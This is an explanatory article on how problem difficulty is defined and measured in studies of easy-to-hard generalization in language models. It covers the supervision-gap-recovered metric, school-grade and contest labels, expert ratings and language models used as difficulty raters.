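# Measuring Problem Difficulty in Studies of Easy-to-Hard Generalization

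## What does an easy-to-hard study need from a measure of difficulty?

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mainly on questions with a known right answer, such as school science, mathematics and trivia. A typical experiment gives a model some high-school questions with their answers and then tests it on college questions. The result depends on which questions the researchers count as easy and which as hard, and there are at least seven families of rules for deciding this.

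Researchers study easy-to-hard generalization because reliable labels for hard problems are scarce. A label is the correct answer attached to an item (one question in a dataset), and most training methods need labels. Almost any adult can label primary-school arithmetic, but few people can label specialised physics, and even they make mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite error rates as high as 40% among PhD holders and PhD students. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 expert-level questions, has the same problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions without changes. They repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

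In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team of physicists (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took that exam's 202 text-only physics questions and audited the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or answer key was wrong in 86 of the 98, the grading was wrong in four, and the model was wrong in eight. They did not audit the other 104, so at least 86 of the 202 questions are faulty. Easy data has errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists invalid questions in school-level mathematics sets that an earlier clean-up had missed. The argument for training on easy items depends only on their labels being more accurate than those of hard items.

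Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the basic problem as having reliable labels for an easy subset of tasks but none for a hard subset. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count easy-to-hard generalization as one of two leading ways to train AI systems for work that people cannot judge reliably, such as deciding whether a body of experiments shows that a new model is safe. (The other is to improve the judging.) They also state the main obstacle, which is that nobody can measure transfer to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. Researchers therefore use "hard" test items whose labels are trustworthy, or are assumed to be, and withhold those labels from the model trained on easy items. As Hase and colleagues concede, this means the experiments cannot test generalization to unsolved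 scientific questions.

### The design and its score

The standard experiment starts from a dataset in which every item has a difficulty value. The researchers cut the items into easy and hard, often dropping a middle band, and reserve some hard items for testing. They then score the same model on those hard items under three conditions:

- after training on easy items;
- after training on an equal number of other hard items;
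- with no training examples at all, which gives the zero-shot baseline.

"Training" here includes prompting with solved examples and fitting a small classifier, as well as adjusting the model's weights. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten examples for prompting and 160 for the other two methods, and they repeated each run with five random draws of training items. The training sets had to be small because hard items are scarce and any used for training can't be used for testing.

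Other studies make different comparisons. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares training on easy mathematics problems with training on the full range of difficulty, rather than with training on hard problems alone. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of training on planning problems with three steps and testing on problems with five.

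To put the three accuracies into one number, Hase and colleagues defined the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard test items. Suppose a model gets 50% of them right with no training, 70% after hard training and 66% after easy training. Easy training then gives 16 of the 20 points gained from hard training, so SGR is 80%. Burns and colleagues had used a similar ratio, performance gap recovered, for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, with the weak model's accuracy as the baseline. Hase and colleagues preferred the strong model's zero-shot accuracy as the baseline because a strong model with no training can already beat a trained weak one.

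Studies should report SGR alongside the three accuracies used to calculate it. If training on either easy or hard data raises a model's accuracy on hard items from 5% to 10%, SGR is 100%, even though the model still gets 90% of those items wrong. A poor zero-shot prompt also inflates SGR by lowering the baseline. If the baseline in the first example were 30% instead of 50%, SGR would rise to 36/40, or 90%, even though the model would have learned nothing more from the easy data.

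A small denominator is a bigger problem. Suppose the baseline is 68%, hard training gives 70% and easy training gives 69%, so SGR is 50%. With 500 test items, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, and scoring every condition on the same items cancels only some of that noise. A one-point change in the easy result would move SGR to 0% or 100%. If hard training happened to score 67%, SGR would be −100%, even though easy training helped.

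This problem arises in published results. Hase and colleagues mostly found SGRs between 70% and 100%, but the widths of their 95% intervals vary greatly. The SGR was 0.96 ± 0.10 on school science questions split by grade, with 1,588 hard test items, and 0.72 ± 0.93 on trivia questions split by reasoning steps, with 427. The trivia interval is consistent with easy data giving no benefit and with it clearly beating hard data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on another subject, sensibly reports such ratios only if the interval for the denominator excludes zero. Sun and colleagues gave up on SGR because their easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on every level, and a "share of the gap" above 100% is hard to interpret.

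In this design, the difficulty measure determines both the easy training items and the hard test items, so changing the measure can change all three accuracies, including the zero-shot baseline.

### The datasets

Five collections of questions recur in these studies:

- ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from US schools, for grades 3 to 8.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, some at high-school and some at college level.
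- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems in mathematics, with worked solutions and no answer choices.
- MATH contains 12,500 competition mathematics problems, each with a level from 1 to 5.
- StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions whose answers require combining several facts.

All five are old by the field's standards, which affects the denominator. In early 2024, Hase and colleagues used eight solved examples to raise the accuracy of the open model Llama-2-70b on GSM8K, across items of all difficulties, from 5% to 56%. On ARC the rise was already small, from 86% to 92%. By late 2025, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* described GSM8K and the high-school mathematics in MMLU as saturated, meaning that strong models answer nearly every question correctly, so there is hardly any gap to recover.

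### Hard for whom, and hard in what way?

An item can be hard for people to solve, hard for a particular model to solve, or hard to label correctly. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse, but an item can have one without the others. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that counting is trivial for people but language models have gotten it wrong. If difficulty is measured by counting failures, an item can also look hard because of its answer key or the way answers are graded. One physics question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asked for an energy without specifying a convention that the number depends on. Two standard conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, and even a skilled solver cannot work out which one the key assumes. In another case, an automatic grader gave no credit for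 P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

The case for easy-to-hard training is that people cannot label hard items, so they should train models on easy ones. Most studies, however, measure how hard items are to solve. This is a reasonable substitute as long as people who cannot solve a problem also cannot label it, but checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. Hase and colleagues include both kinds of difficulty in their list of what makes a problem hard, which covers the time people need to solve it and disagreement among people of similar expertise, which is closer to difficulty in labelling.

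Even within solving, difficulty is a relation between an item and a solver. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, make the dependence explicit. They choose a set *M* of reference models and define the difficulty of a problem *p* as the share that fail it:

$$\widehat{D}_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that answer } p \text{ incorrectly}}{\text{number of models in } M}$$

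A problem's difficulty depends on who is trying to solve it. If difficulty is the share of models that fail, a problem that six of eight models fail scores 0.75, but the same problem may score 0.25 with eight stronger models. Similarly, most engineers can solve a calculus exercise that most schoolchildren can't. Kordi and colleagues asked "difficult for whom?" of six studies, including their own. Two based their measure of difficulty on people, two on language models and two on both. They suspect that reliance on human judgment is one reason the findings conflict. At the least, studies that use different solver populations are investigating different questions.

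### Order, distance and agreement

Some measures of difficulty are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. In MATH, for example, level 4 is meant to be harder than level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. The order is also only approximate. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares the levels with difficulties estimated from models' answers to 500 MATH problems. The median estimated difficulty rises with level overall, but so does the spread, and level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra break the trend.

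An interval scale also has meaningful distances. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use these distances in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place items on an axis from 0 to 1, using a statistical model of who solves which items, and look for the widest stretch with no items. If a model improves only within a band narrower than that stretch, the test can miss the improvement completely, however often one repeats it. One cannot draw this kind of conclusion from levels 1 to 5 alone. But the distances are only as reliable as the statistical model used to estimate them.

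The kind of scale a study needs depends on its claim. Ranking items by difficulty is enough to split a dataset into easy and hard. But a study claiming that transfer weakens in proportion to the distance between training and test difficulty has to measure that distance. Kordi and colleagues sorted items into ten bins with equal numbers of items. The difference in difficulty between bins 1 and 3 may be much larger or smaller than between bins 5 and 7, because bins cover a narrower range where many items are similarly difficult.

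Order is also what researchers usually compare when they ask whether two measures agree. The Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With *n* items, no ties, and *d* for the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Say one measure ranks five items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (With ties, which are everywhere in data with five levels, tied items share an average rank and one computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks.)

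Bao and colleagues compared failure rates among their eight models with human-derived difficulty on two sets of competition mathematics problems. They found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54, which they call moderate agreement, but this is low for splitting a dataset by difficulty. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.35, only about 62% of the items in the harder half by one measure are also in the harder half by the other, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.54, the figure is about 69%.

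### What each family of measures needs

| Family | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or competition level | A level assigned by the source of the item | Order, with many ties |
| Expert rating | Judges who know the field, and a rating scale | Order, with many ties |
| Structure | The item's text, or a worked solution whose steps one can count | A count of words or steps |
| Solver success | Right and wrong answers from many people or models | A failure rate, or a position on a fitted axis |
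| Human completion time | Timed, successful attempts by people with stated skills | Minutes or hours |
| One model's behaviour | Repeated attempts, answer probabilities or reasoning text from that model | A number specific to that model |
| Learnability | Labelled training data and one or more training runs | Bits |

Failure rates, completion times, a model's loss and learnability all require someone to know the right answer, so researchers can use them on the stand-in problems in an experiment but not on the problems that motivate it. Grades, ratings and word counts do not require an answer key, and neither do some signals from a single model, such as how much its answers vary when one rephrases the question. However, researchers can test whether these measures put problems in the right order only where they have labels.

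## What do school grades and competition levels say about difficulty?

The simplest way to sort items is to copy a level that somebody has already given them, such as the grade for which examiners wrote a question or the position of a problem in a mathematics contest. Five sets of labels come up repeatedly:

| Labels | Who chose them | What one label covers | Intended solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC grades | The examiners who wrote the questions | One question | US schoolchildren in that grade |
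| MMLU stages | The dataset's makers, following the exam or course a question came from | A whole subject | People at that stage of education |
| MATH levels 1–5 | The dataset's makers, following a website for contest mathematics | One problem, relative to its subject | School-age contestants |
| Contest positions | Contest organisers and juries | One slot in a contest paper | Contestants who qualified |
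| FrontierMath tiers | The research organisation Epoch AI, which has mathematicians write the problems | One problem | Undergraduates up to research mathematicians |

### School grades and subjects

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, drew ARC's 7,787 questions from 21 sources, including the standardised tests of more than a dozen US states. About two-thirds came from one unnamed provider. The questions span grades 3 to 9. Hase and colleagues used grades 3 to 8, counting grades 3–5 as easy and grade 8 as hard, with grades 6 and 7 in neither group.

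An eighth-grade exam has to cover the eighth-grade curriculum, but it also has to separate strong students from weak ones, so it needs some questions that nearly all of them can answer. Clark and colleagues warn that difficulty overlaps substantially between grades, and their data support this. They ran two simple programs on every ARC question. One searched web text for the answer, and the other picked the option whose words most often occur near the question's words. The share of questions that both programs got wrong was 35% in grade 3 and 33% in grade 8. The programs were crude, but Kordi and colleagues, who ranked ARC questions by the results of thousands of language models, also found that each grade's questions were spread almost evenly from easy to hard.

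A grade mostly reflects when schools teach a topic, so it is a fair guide to the knowledge a question requires but a poor guide to how much reasoning it takes to apply that knowledge. Some educators rate difficulty separately from grade. For example, the questions in *TurkishMMLU* (2024) come from an exam-practice platform for Turkish high schools that lists both a grade and a difficulty level.

MMLU's labels are coarser, because every question in a subject has the same level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) sorts 15,908 questions, which students collected from practice exams, university courses and books, into 57 subjects, some with names like High School Physics or College Chemistry. One sample question in high-school mathematics asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and another asks for the sum *i* + *i*² +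 ... + *i*²⁵⁹, where *i* is the square root of −1. The first takes one subtraction and some care with the endpoints, while the second requires knowing complex numbers and noticing that the powers of *i* repeat every four terms. A study that treats high school as easy and college as hard puts both questions in the easy group.

Advanced questions can also require little more than recall. One Professional Medicine question describes a patient with low calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel is responsible. Anyone who knows that the parathyroid glands control calcium, and which artery supplies them, can answer it.

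Comparing levels across subjects is therefore risky. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 47% on College Medicine but only 30% on Elementary Mathematics, where guessing gives 25%. Hase and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the fields that MMLU covers at both high-school and college level (mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science). That gave them 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions.

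### Competition levels

In mathematics, researchers mostly rely on competitions. In the US, school students start with the AMC 8, 10 and 12, which are multiple-choice tests for progressively older students. High scorers on the AMC 10 and 12 can enter the AIME, which has 15 problems with numerical answers. The best go on to national olympiads, where they write proofs, and a few reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

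Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company and online community for contest mathematics, has a scale from 1 to 10 that covers all these contests. It assigns levels by a problem's position in the exam. Problems 1–10 of the AMC 10 are at level 1, while problems 21–25 are at level 3, as are problems 4–6 of the AIME. The version in *Less is More Tokens* (2025) includes the warning that all levels are estimates and refer to averages, so a given year's problem 5 may be much easier or harder than its listed level. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad-level problems, also takes its ratings from AoPS, on the grounds that a competition's difficulty and popularity are not enough to determine the difficulty of its problems.

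*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) also followed AoPS but used only five levels. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are at level 1 and the hardest are at level 5. The first few problems of an AMC 8 are often at level 1, and AIME problems are at level 5. This makes level 5 very broad, since the version of the ten-level scale in *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) puts the first three AIME problems at level 2 and the last three at level 6. Because MATH's levels are relative to a subject, a level 3 problem in precalculus may be harder than a level 4 problem in prealgebra.

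Sun and colleagues pooled the subjects in MATH, training on levels 1–3 and treating levels 4 and 5 as hard, which puts about 45% of the problems in the easy group. They found that among models trained on easy problems, those trained to judge solutions transfer to hard problems better than those trained to write them. A 34-billion-parameter model with human supervision only for levels 1–3 got 52.5% of 500 MATH test problems right when such a judge was used to choose among 1,024 attempts per problem.

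Their results by level are less impressive than the overall scores. They also used a judge to reward a smaller model during further training, which raised its overall accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%. Nearly all of that gain was on the easy problems, levels 1–3, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%.

### Expected and actual difficulty at an olympiad

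A problem's position in a contest reflects how hard the jury expected it to be, and contestants' marks are often public, so anyone can check whether the jury was right. The IMO has six problems worth 7 points each, three on each of two days. The problems are meant to get harder within each day, so 1 and 4 are intended to be easy, 2 and 5 medium, and 3 and 6 hard. In 2011, the jury chose the six from 30 candidates on the IMO 2011 problem selection committee's *IMO 2011 shortlist*.

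Problem 2 that year was about a "windmill", a line that turns around one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to prove that one can choose the starting position so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely often. The six members of Canada's team earned these totals, out of a possible 42 points per problem, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution*:

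| Problem | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difficulty | Easy | Easy | Medium | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Team's points | 42 | 42 | 4 | 34 | 9 | 1 |

The team got 34 points on one medium problem but only 4 on the other, fewer than it got on the supposedly hard problem 3. Those 4 points came from four contestants who got one each, and a student's report, the UK IMO Register's *IMO 2011*, mentions a single "charity mark" for proving a trivial fact about the windmill.

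Yet the expected and actual orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.85. In the table's column order, the expected ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and the actual ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 5, 3, 4 and 6. The correlation is high despite one bad mistake because the jury was right about the two easiest problems and the hardest one. A study that used the jury's labels would still have put problem 2 in the wrong group.

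Six contestants are a small sample, but the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown also concludes from the contest's results that problem 2 was probably much harder than the organisers expected. In a report on the UK IMO Register, the problem's author recalls that a few IMO experts tried it before the contest and none solved it. The shortlist still had it as C3, a position the author considers appropriate for an easy or easy-medium combinatorics problem. The windmill problem requires hardly any mathematical knowledge, only an unusual way of looking at the situation, so a label based on the syllabus would have been just as misleading.

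Marks are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Contestants who trusted the order and kept working on problem 2 had less time for problem 3, which probably lowered their marks on that problem too.

Juries often rank problems correctly by difficulty. At the 2025 ELMO, a smaller contest with the same format, average marks fell from 5.34 to 3.05 to 0.80 on the first day and from 3.93 to 2.30 to 0.32 on the second. But problems 1 and 4, which have the same nominal difficulty, differed by 1.4 points.

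The difficulty of a whole contest also varies from year to year. According to the IMO's *Results*, contestants earned 42% of the available points in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 44% in 2025. The cut-offs for a gold medal in those years were 32, 29 and 35 points. The contestants change as well, but the problems probably account for part of the variation. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses an olympiad coach's ratings to show that the 2025 exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two.

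Researchers who build new datasets can test their levels on people in advance. *FATE* (2025) is a series of algebra problems written in a language that computers can check. People solved 73% of the problems at one level and 21% at the next, and language models' accuracy also fell.

### How models do across the levels

Older models generally did worse at higher levels. In 2021, a version of GPT-2 solved about 15% of MATH's level 1 problems and 4% of its level 5 problems. Once a model answers nearly every item in a dataset correctly, however, its accuracy can no longer differ much between levels. If a model answers 97% of items correctly and half the items are hard, its accuracy on easy and hard items can differ by at most six points.

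Until recently, FrontierMath was difficult enough to show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Even these descriptions are loose, since *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) places Tiers 1–3 at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, solved 38% (±3) of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19% (±6) of those in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Faulty problems are unlikely to explain the drop, because they were no more common in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4.

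*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, in a test with no limit on computing. Epoch AI had suggested that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. A score that high leaves little room for accuracy to differ among the easier tiers.

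The order of difficulty can also differ between models and people. Epoch AI points out that no publicly available model solved problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, the easiest for people, in a test that summer. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which the coach had rated much harder, in at least one of four attempts. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, which was also by far the hardest for people. Problem 1 becomes easy when one pictures a triangle and removes one of its sides, but the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for that step.

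### What the labels are good for

Grades and contest levels are easy to copy, and anyone can reproduce a split such as "levels 1–3 against levels 4–5" from public data. Researchers can still choose a convenient cut-off, but they can't move individual items after seeing the results. The original labels also don't depend on any model, so researchers learn something about a model when its accuracy falls from one grade to the next. If they instead define hard items as those that models fail, low accuracy on the hard set is partly built in.

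School grades also suit the purpose of easy-to-hard training because they indicate roughly who could label a question. Hase and colleagues define a question's grade level as the education that would typically enable someone to answer it.

Recent studies still use these labels where they exist. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) uses MATH's levels, but it also uses 3,136 problems from six other sources for which it has no levels. Some researchers fill such gaps by asking a language model to assign levels. *Less is More Tokens* and *Closing the Data Loop* both include prompts that contain the AoPS scale and instructions to rate a problem from 1 to 10. This extends the scale to problems that never appeared in a contest, but the ratings then depend on the model and may change if researchers use a different one.

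## How reliable are people and models at judging difficulty?

Most questions have no grade level or contest position, so researchers have to rely on judgments of how hard they are. Examiners have made such judgments for decades, and language models now make them too. Both do better than chance, but neither is accurate enough to sort individual questions into easy and hard with much confidence.

### Rating schemes

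The simplest scheme is an expert score of 1, 2 or 3, for easy, medium or hard. The ARC science questions that Hase and colleagues used have such scores, as well as ratings of the thinking skill each requires. These ratings are based on a taxonomy that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. The skills, from simplest to most complex, are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating. Hase and colleagues counted the first two as easy and the last two as hard.

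American schools also use Webb's Depth of Knowledge, which has four levels: recall and reproduction, skills and concepts, strategic thinking and reasoning, and extended thinking. In Hess's (2010) science examples, using a routine formula is at level 1 and a river study that must account for several variables is at level 4.

A teacher of 13-year-olds might rate two questions as follows:

| Question | Expert score | Bloom's skill | Depth of Knowledge |
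|---|---|---|---|
| A rock has a mass of 30 g and a volume of 10 cm³. What is its density? | 1 (easy) | 3 (applying) | 1 (recall) |
| What is the melting point of tungsten? | 3 (hard) | 1 (remembering) | 1 (recall) |

Bloom's skills and Webb's levels describe the kind of thinking a question requires, not its difficulty. Hardly any pupils know the melting point of tungsten, for example, but answering takes only memory. Common Core Institute's *Webb's Depth of Knowledge* (2013) tells teachers to rate the complexity of the thinking and not the difficulty of the task. According to a school handout, also called *Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, several level 1 tasks do not add up to a level 2 task. A calculation with twenty routine steps therefore stays at level 1, even if most pupils make a mistake somewhere.

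A study that splits questions by Bloom's skills tests whether training on recall transfers to analysis, which may not show much about transfer from easy to hard questions. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) was similar whether questions were split by the expert score (0.98 ± 0.36) or by Bloom's skills (1.00 ± 0.20), though the first interval is too wide to rule out a sizeable difference.

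### Agreement between raters

Researchers often check ratings by asking two people to rate the same items. The share of identical ratings is easy to compute but can mislead. If two raters each randomly call 80% of items easy and the rest hard, they will still agree on about 68% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. A version called quadratic weighted kappa also penalises large disagreements more than small ones, which suits ordered levels:

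$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

Here *K* is the number of levels, *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of items that one rater puts at level *i* and the other at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the ratings were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two teachers each call 40 items easy, 40 medium and 20 hard. They agree on 70 items and differ by one level on the other 30. With three levels, a one-level difference has a weight of 1/4 and a two-level difference has a weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 7.5. Unrelated ratings would produce 48 one-level differences and 16 two-level differences, for a disagreement of 12 + 16 = 28. Kappa is 1 − 7.5/28, or 0.73.

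Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about difficulty. If two teachers judge questions by their length, they will agree almost perfectly, whether or not long questions are harder. To measure accuracy, researchers have to give the questions to the people they are meant for and count how many answer each one correctly.

### Experts' predictions and students' results

Many exam boards set pass marks by expert judgment, so they have good reason to check how well experts judge difficulty. In the Angoff method, experts estimate what share of barely competent candidates will answer each question correctly, and the pass mark is the sum of these estimates. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, takes 0.6 as a representative correlation between experts' estimates and actual difficulty. In a simulation with a 60-mark test,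 judgments of that quality put the pass mark within one mark of the correct value only about half the time, and were off by at least three marks about a quarter of the time.

Experts are better at ranking questions than at estimating success rates, so some researchers ask only for comparisons. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, analysed six mathematics papers from the GCSE, an exam that English pupils take at about 16. Judges had looked at pairs of questions and picked the harder one in each pair. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these choices into a single scale by giving each question a value *d* such that

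$$P(\text{judge picks } i \text{ as harder than } j) = \frac{e^{d_i}}{e^{d_i}+e^{d_j}}$$

More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper, so their results measured actual difficulty precisely. Correlations between judged and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value.

For comparison, Benton ranked the questions using only the marks of single candidates drawn at random. On most of the papers, one candidate's marks predicted the whole population's results about as well as the judges did, and five candidates' marks nearly always predicted them better. Proper trials are more accurate still, such as those run by England's Standards and Testing Agency, which tries out questions for primary schools on about a thousand pupils. For the 2017 mathematics test, the difficulties from the trial and the real exam correlated at 0.976.

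A correlation also makes expert judgment sound more useful than it is. If ratings correlate with difficulty at *r*, predictions from them have a typical error of about √(1 − *r*²) times the spread in difficulty, or 80% of the spread when *r* is 0.6. On the GCSE papers, the average mark on a question varied by about 22 percentage points around the mean, and using the judges' ratings to predict it reduced the typical error only to about 20 points.

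Correlations also rise when a test covers a wider range of difficulty, because judges can easily tell single-digit addition from algebra. This partly explains why earlier studies seem to conflict. In the studies Benton lists, correlations range from 0.18 for a road haulage exam to 0.84 for school arithmetic. But the road haulage judges' ratings had a typical error of 17 points, smaller than the 19 points in a study of SAT mathematics with a correlation of 0.79. Experts in easy-to-hard studies should therefore separate third-grade from college questions well, but their ratings within a single exam deserve much less trust.

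Publishers' difficulty labels are no better. *Deep-IRT* (2019), a paper on tracking what students know, reports a correlation of 0.40 between a publisher's difficulty levels for its exercises and students' actual results.

Researchers sometimes also cite the large literature on how well teachers judge their pupils. Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* combines earlier meta-analyses of this literature. These studies compare teachers' judgments of students' abilities with the students' test scores, so they don't measure how well teachers judge the difficulty of problems. For example, a teacher can know which students are good at fractions without knowing which fraction problem most of the class will get wrong.

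### Why experts misjudge

Someone who knows a subject well has trouble imagining not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. An algebra teacher sees solving 3(*x* − 2) = 12 as a single step. A beginner has to decide what to do with the bracket, multiply both terms, keep track of the minus sign and undo two operations in the right order, and can make a mistake at each step. The IMO jury may have underestimated how hard the windmill problem was for the same reason, since it looks easy to anyone who knows the solution.

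The curse of knowledge only partly fits the evidence. Bramley notes that judges tend to underestimate the difficulty of hard items, as the curse of knowledge predicts, but also to overestimate the difficulty of easy ones. Uncertainty alone would produce both errors, since a judge who is unsure does best to guess near the middle. Both uncertainty and the curse of knowledge probably affect experts' judgments.

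Even a difficulty rating that is accurate for schoolchildren may be a poor guide to what is hard for language models. Kordi and colleagues make this argument about human measures in general. Estimating how long a task will take is a separate judgment with its own errors.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate thousands of items cheaply, and their training data includes a lot of writing about what students find difficult. But they solve most school questions easily, so the curse of knowledge might affect them even more than it affects experts.

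Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with 21 models and questions whose difficulty was known from students' results. They gave each model a question and its correct answer and asked how difficult the question was. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the models' ratings and actual difficulty:

| Exam | Items | Average correlation |
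|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 |

The average over all four exams was 0.28. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Capable models gave most questions similar ratings and mostly underestimated their difficulty.

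The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with students' results, particularly among the stronger models. Their mistakes are therefore correlated, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence of a problem's difficulty than it seems.

More than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues also ranked the questions by which models got them wrong. They report that this ranking matched the questions' difficulty for students even less well than the models' ratings did, which is true of the best models' ratings. The ranking's correlations with student difficulty, from 0.13 to 0.39, were about the same as the average model's.

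The results are similar for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10, using up to eight types of prompt. They compared the ratings with official difficulty values, which come from a statistical model of students' answers. The highest correlation for any model's best prompt was 0.37, which is slightly inflated because they chose the best prompts after seeing the results.

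Every model rated the questions too easy on average, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Guessing the average difficulty for every question would have given a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any model achieved with its best prompt, although it couldn't rank the questions. The models worked from English translations and written descriptions of the figures, which probably made the task harder. For example, students found mathematics questions with figures easier than those without, but the models rated both kinds about the same.

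Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label 217 reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best among the language models they prompted, with a weighted kappa of 0.578 and 62% of its labels correct. GPT-5 scored only 0.198 at its default setting and labelled no questions hard. Its kappa fell from 0.410 with minimal reasoning to 0.217 with the maximum. The later GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions as easy.

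This study and the one by Li and colleagues share three authors, and the two studies' correlations for SAT reading and writing questions match almost exactly for each model. They should count as one piece of evidence about those questions.

*Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) compares models only with expert raters. It uses 10,004 English sentences that two experts had placed on a six-level scale for language learners. The open model GPT-OSS-120B put 30 of the sentences in the top two levels, while Qwen3, also open, put 436 there. Ehara then tried to flag the labels that an expert would dispute. Given one disputed label and one undisputed label, the main method picked out the disputed one 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did much better on the few labels it flagged most strongly.

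### What improves the models' ratings

Several methods improve the ratings, but none makes them as good as a trial with students. All the figures below are Spearman correlations with students' results, and the last three rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average a model's ratings over four prompts (no role, weak, average and strong student), mean of 21 models | 0.28 | 0.35 |
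| The same, for GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Average the ratings of the 14 best models, SAT mathematics | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Ask GPT-5 to rate questions as a weak student, reading and writing | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Turn off most of the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers, reading and writing | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Train a small model on about 1,000 labelled questions instead of prompting GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

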